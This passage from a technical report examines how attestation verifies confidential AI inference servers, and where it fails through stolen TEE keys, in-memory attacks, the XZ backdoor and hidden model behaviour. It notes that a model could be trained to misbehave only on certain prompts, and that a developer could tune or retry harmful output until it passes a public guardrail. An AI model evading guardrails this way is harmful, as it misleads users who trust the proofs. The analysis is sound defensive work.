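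NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* sets out the architecture's "reference deployment bill of materials", which lists what to record about an installation and who is responsible for each part. It covers servers, firmware, networks and test procedures, most of which an ordinary SBOM omits. But it doesn't cover the libraries inside the virtual machine, so it can't replace an SBOM.

NVIDIA doesn't mark which entries attestation checks. Comparing the list with the evidence in NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* suggests roughly this division:

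| Area of the list | What attestation checks | What people only document |
|---|---|---|
| Server and accelerators | The processor's protection and the GPU's identity and confidential mode | Server model, memory, drives, network cards, switches |
| Firmware and host software | Firmware that the processor and GPU report, and OVMF | Host operating system and kernel, QEMU, most BIOS settings |
| Virtual machine | The image and the approved launch settings | The procedure for capturing measurements |
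| Key-release service | Nothing | Version, owner, policy, key identifiers |
| Model and start-up service | The start-up service, if it is in the measured image | Storage location, policy versions |
| Network and identity | Nothing outside the virtual machine | Firewall rules, addresses, gateway certificates |
| Test materials | Nothing | Sample keys, expected errors, instructions |

The launch measurement doesn't cover the encrypted weights, but the virtual machine can check their digest and signature when it fetches them.

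Documented entries can be wrong without causing a failure. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* contains a completed record for a Dell server with two AMD EPYC 9555 processors, which it labels "Genoa". The 9555 belongs to the next generation, Turin. An AMD launch measurement depends on the processor model given to the virtual machine, so someone who relied on the label could calculate the wrong reference value.

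The same record lists the BIOS version, the GPU's firmware and several other items for people to confirm by hand. The requirement for the virtual machine image is stricter, because somebody must register its digest as a reference value before the key service releases a production key.

Whether an unattested entry matters depends on who controls it. The firewall rules protect the customer from a virtual machine sending prompts elsewhere, and the customer's side can set and inspect those rules without attestation. In the completed record, they allow outbound connections only to a few named services. The key service is more of a concern for the model's owner, because NVIDIA's flow places it on the customer's premises. The owner needs some assurance that the customer can't take the key from it, and a report from the model server doesn't provide that.

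### Looking for a vulnerable decoder

Neither Tinfoil nor Google includes an SBOM in the checks it describes. Both verify digests, which don't show users which components the approved software contains. If the flaw in the invented JPEG2000 decoder were real, users couldn't tell from the digests alone whether it affected them.

A Tinfoil user could find the container's name in the configuration file, download the container if it is public, and scan it. The scan might miss a decoder hidden inside a Python package, but the user could also inspect the files directly. Because the configuration file is part of the measured chain, the user would also know which releases to avoid.

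Researchers could search the programs that Apple has published for PCC, though not a release still within its 90 days. An SBOM would make this much quicker, and Apple may provide one. ConductAtlas' *Verifiable Transparency and Public Software Inspection* quotes the security guide as requiring "a signed Software Bill of Materials" with the images, but Apple's two announcements don't mention it. The quoted passage also doesn't show whether the list would include individual libraries such as the decoder.

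A Google user would have only the digests of the application programs and couldn't tell from them whether any program included the decoder. If a new digest appeared the next day, the user couldn't tell whether the new program contained the fix. The user would have to ask Google about both.

The customer in NVIDIA's design would be in a similar position, even though it owns the machine. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* makes the model's owner responsible for securing the virtual machine image. Unless the model's owner supplies an SBOM, the customer could have a vulnerable server on its network and no way to find out.

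| | Tinfoil | Apple PCC | Google Private AI Compute (November 2025) | NVIDIA's design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers measured | Firmware, kernel, RAM disk and command line, which leads to the configuration | All code on the server; on Google Cloud, Apple's rules also cover the host | First modifiable code to operating system, plus application programs | Firmware, virtual machine image, launch settings, GPU |
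| What is public | Source code, releases and expected measurements | Measurements, program images and some source code | Digests of application programs | Up to the companies involved |
| Source of reference values | Signed GitHub releases | Apple's public log | Google's internal records | Model's owner and hardware makers |
| Who compares | User's program checks the router, which checks the model server | User's device | Google | Verifier used by the key service |
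| Weights | Root hash that anyone can recompute for public models | Integrity protection, but no promise of a public digest | No digest described | Encrypted, with a digest and signature |
| SBOM | Not part of the described check | Reported by ConductAtlas, unconfirmed | Not described | Not requested for software inside the virtual machine |
| Main matters of trust | Chip makers, and the router's acceptance of new releases | Apple's keys; on Google Cloud, several vendors | Google as a whole | Hardware makers and whoever runs the key service |

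## What can pass the check and still be unsafe?

The example server can still leak a prompt or give a harmful answer even if its boot measurements have no gaps, its SBOM is complete and its verifier makes no errors. An attacker may have stolen the key that signs the hardware's reports, or may change the software in memory after the machine has measured it. An approved component may contain a backdoor, and the right software may run a model that behaves badly.

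### When an attacker has the signing key

Every check depends on a signing key that must stay secret, but researchers extracted such keys in autumn 2025. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at Ritual, a company that uses this hardware, describes two of the attacks. WireTap took less than 45 minutes to extract a key from an older Intel server, and TEE.fail took about 15 minutes on a newer one with TDX. Both attacks required physical access and about $1,000 of equipment attached to the server's memory. The TEE.fail researchers then forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

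Other researchers have since forged reports in different ways. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a small device that makes a processor read old data as if it were new. The attack works because Intel's and AMD's memory encryption keeps data secret but doesn't show whether it is current. The attacker also needs control of the server, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

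Two attacks on AMD processors need no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the first, Fabricked, succeeded every time. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes the second, which also lets a malicious host read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory.

| Attack | Reported | Access the attacker needs | Reports that researchers forged |
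|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | Physical | Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Physical | Intel TDX |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | Control of the host's firmware and software | AMD SEV-SNP |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Physical, plus control of the host | Intel TDX |
| Mior | November 2026 | Control of the host | AMD SEV-SNP |

An attacker may need only brief physical access. DDRop's device takes minutes to install, and KU Leuven reports that "limited physical access" to the motherboard was enough for Battering RAM, a related attack from 2025.

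AMD issued firmware patches for Fabricked, so a verifier can refuse machines with older firmware. AMD's signing key depends on the firmware version, which should stop an unpatched machine from passing as a patched one. The physical attacks are harder to deal with. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats Intel's position that such attacks are out of scope, and lists Xeon 6, the family that includes the example server's Xeon 6767P, among the affected processors. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no mitigations. The Ritual engineer adds that no microcode update can fix the memory encryption, so the weakness will last as long as the hardware does.

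Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says this hardware is meant to separate whoever runs the chip from whoever secures it and whoever controls the data. But a cloud company that runs the chip can also open the server, so if physical attacks are out of scope, users have much less protection from the company.

### What a forged report does to the chain

A dishonest operator can buy a server, take as long as it needs to extract the server's key, and then run the model on an unprotected machine that copies every prompt. When a user's verifier sends a nonce, the operator uses the extracted key to sign a report containing that nonce, the approved register values and the unprotected machine's connection key.

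An attacker who has stolen an attestation key can pass all the verifier's checks until Intel learns of the theft and revokes the key. The certificates lead to Intel's root, the event log replays correctly, and the build statement matches. The SBOM is also accurate, but the software it describes never handles the prompt.

SecurityWeek reports that keys stolen through TEE.fail can also undermine NVIDIA's confidential computing. The GPU's report may be genuine, but the verifier relies on the processor's report to show that the virtual machine uses that GPU. Hardware-signed build certificates are just as vulnerable, since an attacker with a build machine's key could attribute a doctored image to clean source code.

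The best available response is to check where the processor is. A TDX report shows that a processor is genuine, but a machine in a garage produces the same kind of report as one in a guarded data centre. Intel has therefore proposed the Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a hosting company signs a statement that it controls the processor with a particular identifier. The identifier is already in every TDX report, so a verifier could reject processors that no accepted company vouches for. The tools for this had not shipped when the Ritual engineer wrote about it. Another project, Proof of Cloud, sends people to confirm that a provider has the hardware. This is slow because they have to check each processor.

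Both proposals stop outsiders with stolen keys, but not a hosting company that attacks a processor it has vouched for. Apple's two-vendor rule for Private Cloud Compute on Google's machines goes further.

Using several operators solves only part of the problem. If they all run the same job, one honest operator can expose a false result, but each operator that holds a secret is another place it can leak from. For example, sending a prompt to two servers would help the user check the answer but would make the prompt less private.

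### Software that changes in memory

*Vordr* (Koirala, Vuong and colleagues, 2026) notes that attestation of confidential virtual machines mainly guarantees their state at boot. Such attestation would therefore have missed the crafted image that let attackers run code in vLLM.

Some earlier systems record the path a program takes through its code. An attacker can evade them by changing only the data, so that the program follows a normal path with the wrong values. In *EXIA*, Huang, Kao and colleagues (2026) measure the program's inputs instead, because they reason that such attacks start when the host gives the program something the user didn't send.

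EXIA puts a small recorder in a more privileged part of the protected machine than the program. Whenever an input arrives, the recorder copies it to memory that the host can't change, hashes it and extends a running digest, much as a TPM extends a register:

E_new = H(E_old ‖ H(input))

The program receives each input only after the recorder has hashed it. The user's software does the same calculation with the inputs it sent and compares the result with the one returned with the answer. If they match, the program started in a known state and received exactly those inputs in that order. A malicious input from the host may still take over the program, but the program can't reach the recorder to erase the hash.

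Huang and colleagues built one version of EXIA for AMD SEV-SNP and another for Penglai, a research design for RISC-V processors. They tested it on two small vulnerable programs they wrote, one with a buffer overflow and one that uses memory after releasing it. EXIA handled both, but two programs written for the test are weak evidence.

The performance tests are more extensive. On the AMD machine, EXIA added 0.44 to 5.89% to the training time of two small image classifiers and 0.53 to 18.3% to their inference time. The slowdown was greatest when inputs arrived one at a time. Training a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 took 0.47% longer on an emulated Penglai machine, but emulation is a poor guide to performance on real hardware.

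On the AMD machine, hashing took 1.51 milliseconds for each 4-kilobyte page. A short prompt fits on one page, so a user wouldn't notice the delay. Hashing the example server's weights would take about 55 minutes at that rate, so the weights would need a faster hash or a separate check. Huang and colleagues suggest hashing in parallel or using special processor instructions.

The larger problem for a model server is that the verifier has to know every input. This is possible when the program trains on public data or serves one user. But the example server handles prompts from many people at once, so a user can't recompute the digest without seeing everyone else's prompts. If one customer sends the crafted image, as could have happened with the vLLM flaw, EXIA as it stands offers the other customers no practical check. An operator could give each customer a separate virtual machine, but this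 would be expensive.

EXIA also accepts harmful inputs that the user actually sent. Huang and colleagues classify the resulting failures as reliability problems, not security problems. That seems too generous when a company forwards its customers' images to a model, because the company's record would include the malicious image and the digests would match. EXIA also doesn't detect attacks that only read data.

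An easier precaution is to restart the server regularly from a frozen image. This removes malicious code that exists only in memory, but the attacker can return through the same flaw until somebody fixes it.

### XZ Utils before and after its discovery

Unaltered software can pass the check and still be unsafe if the approved version is already malicious. XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most Linux systems, is the clearest example. Somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for about two years, became a maintainer, and released two versions with a backdoor, 5.6.0 on 24 February 2024 and 5.6.1 on 9 March. On affected systems, the backdoor let anyone with a particular private key run commands through the SSH server, the program that handles remote logins.

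Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that SSH logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. He investigated and reported the backdoor on 29 March. Until then, most of the methods in this chain would have approved it:

| Check | Before 29 March 2024 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| SBOM | Lists a genuine release | Identifies images with 5.6.0 or 5.6.1 |
| Release signature | Valid | Still valid |
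| Vulnerability database | No entry | Critical flaw |
| Rebuild from the release archive | Reproduces the backdoor | Reproduces the backdoor |
| Comparison of the archive with the repository | Reveals an extra build script | Helps explain the attack |
| Platform measurement | Matches the approved image | Shows which servers still run it |

Comparing the release archive with the public repository was the only real chance of an early warning. The backdoor's code was in the repository, disguised as test files, but the script that activated it was only in the archive, so a build from the repository would have left the backdoor inactive. However, release archives often contain generated files that aren't in the repository, and a reviewer could easily have assumed the script was one of them.

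After the discovery, a verifier can withdraw approval from every affected image, as it could have done for LiteLLM. If it kept old evidence, it can also find out which servers ran the backdoor during the 34 days after its first release, and therefore whose keys and prompts were at risk. The file digests help because version numbers can be misleading. Debian replaced the bad release with a package labelled "5.6.1+really5.4.5", which contains the older, clean code but would still be flagged by a simple search for "5.6.1".

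Build records would also have helped. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, delayed the beta of version 24.04 by a week and rebuilt every package it had built since the bad code appeared. The example server runs a later update of that version. With an attested record of the software on each package's build machine, Canonical might have been able to rebuild fewer packages.

The best defense against an undiscovered backdoor is probably to run less software. A dedicated model server doesn't need an SSH server, and the XZ Utils backdoor couldn't be exploited without one. A verifier with a copy of the measured disk can confirm that it contains no SSH server. Waiting 60 days before adopting new releases would also have avoided the backdoor, but it would delay urgent security fixes unless the operator made exceptions for them.

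### The right model can behave badly

Even perfect software can serve a harmful model. A digest identifies the weights exactly, but it doesn't indicate what the model will do. Changing one parameter produces an unrelated digest, whether the change makes the model dangerous or has no noticeable effect. A publisher could train a model to give sound advice except when asked about a rival's product, and the weights would still have a valid digest, signature and training record. Nobody can reliably find such behaviour by inspecting the weights of a nine-billion-parameter model.

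The digest is still useful because it connects a model to its test results, although the user has to trust whoever reported them.

Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, let the hardware vouch for the test. A Python script inside an Intel SGX enclave hashes the model and the data, does the calculation, and has the processor sign the result together with the digests. Their prototype produces four kinds of signed statement:

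| Claim | What the statement ties together |
|---|---|
| The training data has a certain make-up | H(training data), the measured proportions |
| The model came from this training run | H(model), H(architecture), H(training data), H(settings) |
| The model has this accuracy | H(model), H(test data), the score |
| The model gave this answer | H(model), H(input), H(output) |

A verifier can join statements that share a digest. For example, the second and third together show how well a model with a known training set performed. The verifier also needs a list of approved scripts, because otherwise a dishonest provider could write a script that always reports 99%.

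Duddu and colleagues tested six small classifiers, the largest with 14.7 million parameters. Signing added at most 0.35% to the time for an accuracy test and 0.32% to the time for training. It added between 39% and 3,955% to the time for a single prediction, because a hardware signature took about 30 milliseconds and some predictions took less than one millisecond. To reduce this overhead, the hardware can certify an ordinary signing key once, and that key can then sign each answer. The paper's table gives the remaining overhead as 0.17 to 1.17%, but the timings in the same table imply 17 to 117%, so the decimal point seems to be in the wrong place.

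Laminator is too slow for language models because it doesn't use a GPU. Its successor, PAL\*M (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), combines Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H100. Large training sets stay on an untrusted disk, and the program reads their records in random order, so an ordinary hash would change from run to run. PAL\*M uses a hash that gives the same result in any order.

A standard knowledge test on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 took 7.9 minutes with PAL*M and 7.7 without it when the test data fitted in memory. Answering a single prompt took 43 seconds with PAL*M instead of 15, mostly because of hashing. PAL*M increased the total time for a longer session only from 227 to 256 seconds, because hashing took almost as long as it did for the single prompt.

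There may be no proof that the statements refer to the same data or weights. In *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, Asokan gives the example of a developer who cleans and reformats training data before use. The digest of the converted data no longer matches the one in the statement about the data's make-up, so PAL*M adds a signed statement for the conversion. The example server has a similar problem if its evidence contains a dm-verity root hash and the test result contains an ordinary hash of the weights file. Somebody has to show that both hashes refer to the same weights.

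A signed score is also only as informative as the test. Duddu and colleagues write that attestation guarantees "the computations done, not their correctness". A provider could choose an easy test or train the model on the answers. An independent body can certify the test data, but a model that misbehaves only on rare prompts may still score well. And since the processor signs the score, someone who steals its key can forge the score too.

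### Proving that a guardrail ran

Instead of predicting how a model will behave, a service can screen each answer. A *guardrail* is software that checks a model's inputs, outputs or actions and blocks those that break a rule. Users normally have to take the operator's word that it is switched on. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, designed a way to prove it without revealing the rest of the service:

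1. The developer puts a public guardrail and a public wrapper program in a protected environment, which measures both.
2. The wrapper loads the developer's private agent, including its secret instructions, and handles everything that goes in or out.
3. For each input *x*, the wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and obtains a response *r*.
4. The hardware signs the measurement together with H(*x*, *r*).
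5. The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with the public code, and recomputes the hash from the input and response.

Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on AWS Nitro Enclaves. Verification caught all ten attempts to modify the guardrail's code, all 100 altered responses, and all 100 altered reports. Generating responses and running the guardrail took 25 to 38% longer than on an ordinary server, and creating a proof took another tenth of a second. The rented machine cost $0.192 an hour instead of about $0.01, because the enclave needs much more memory.

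In these tests, the safety model ran outside the enclave. The wrapper sent text through OpenRouter to Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies unsafe content. The proof therefore shows that approved code requested a classification, but not which model produced it. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust such outside services. On the example server, the builder could avoid relying on them by running the safety model inside the same virtual machine and including its weights in the measurements.

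The guardrail Llama Guard caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe. Loki, a tool that checks facts by searching the web, caught 81% of false claims but accepted only 61% of true ones. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety.

Because the guardrail is public, a malicious developer can practise against it in private until harmful answers get through. Trying repeatedly may also work. If each harmful answer had an independent 54% chance of being caught, at least one of three attempts would get through 84% of the time, and the developer could send that one with a valid proof.

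The private agent is also a risk because outsiders haven't seen it. If it can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail without changing the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest restricting the private part to text instructions that the machine can't execute. They also want users to insist on guardrails that researchers have tested publicly, since few users could judge a guardrail from its code.
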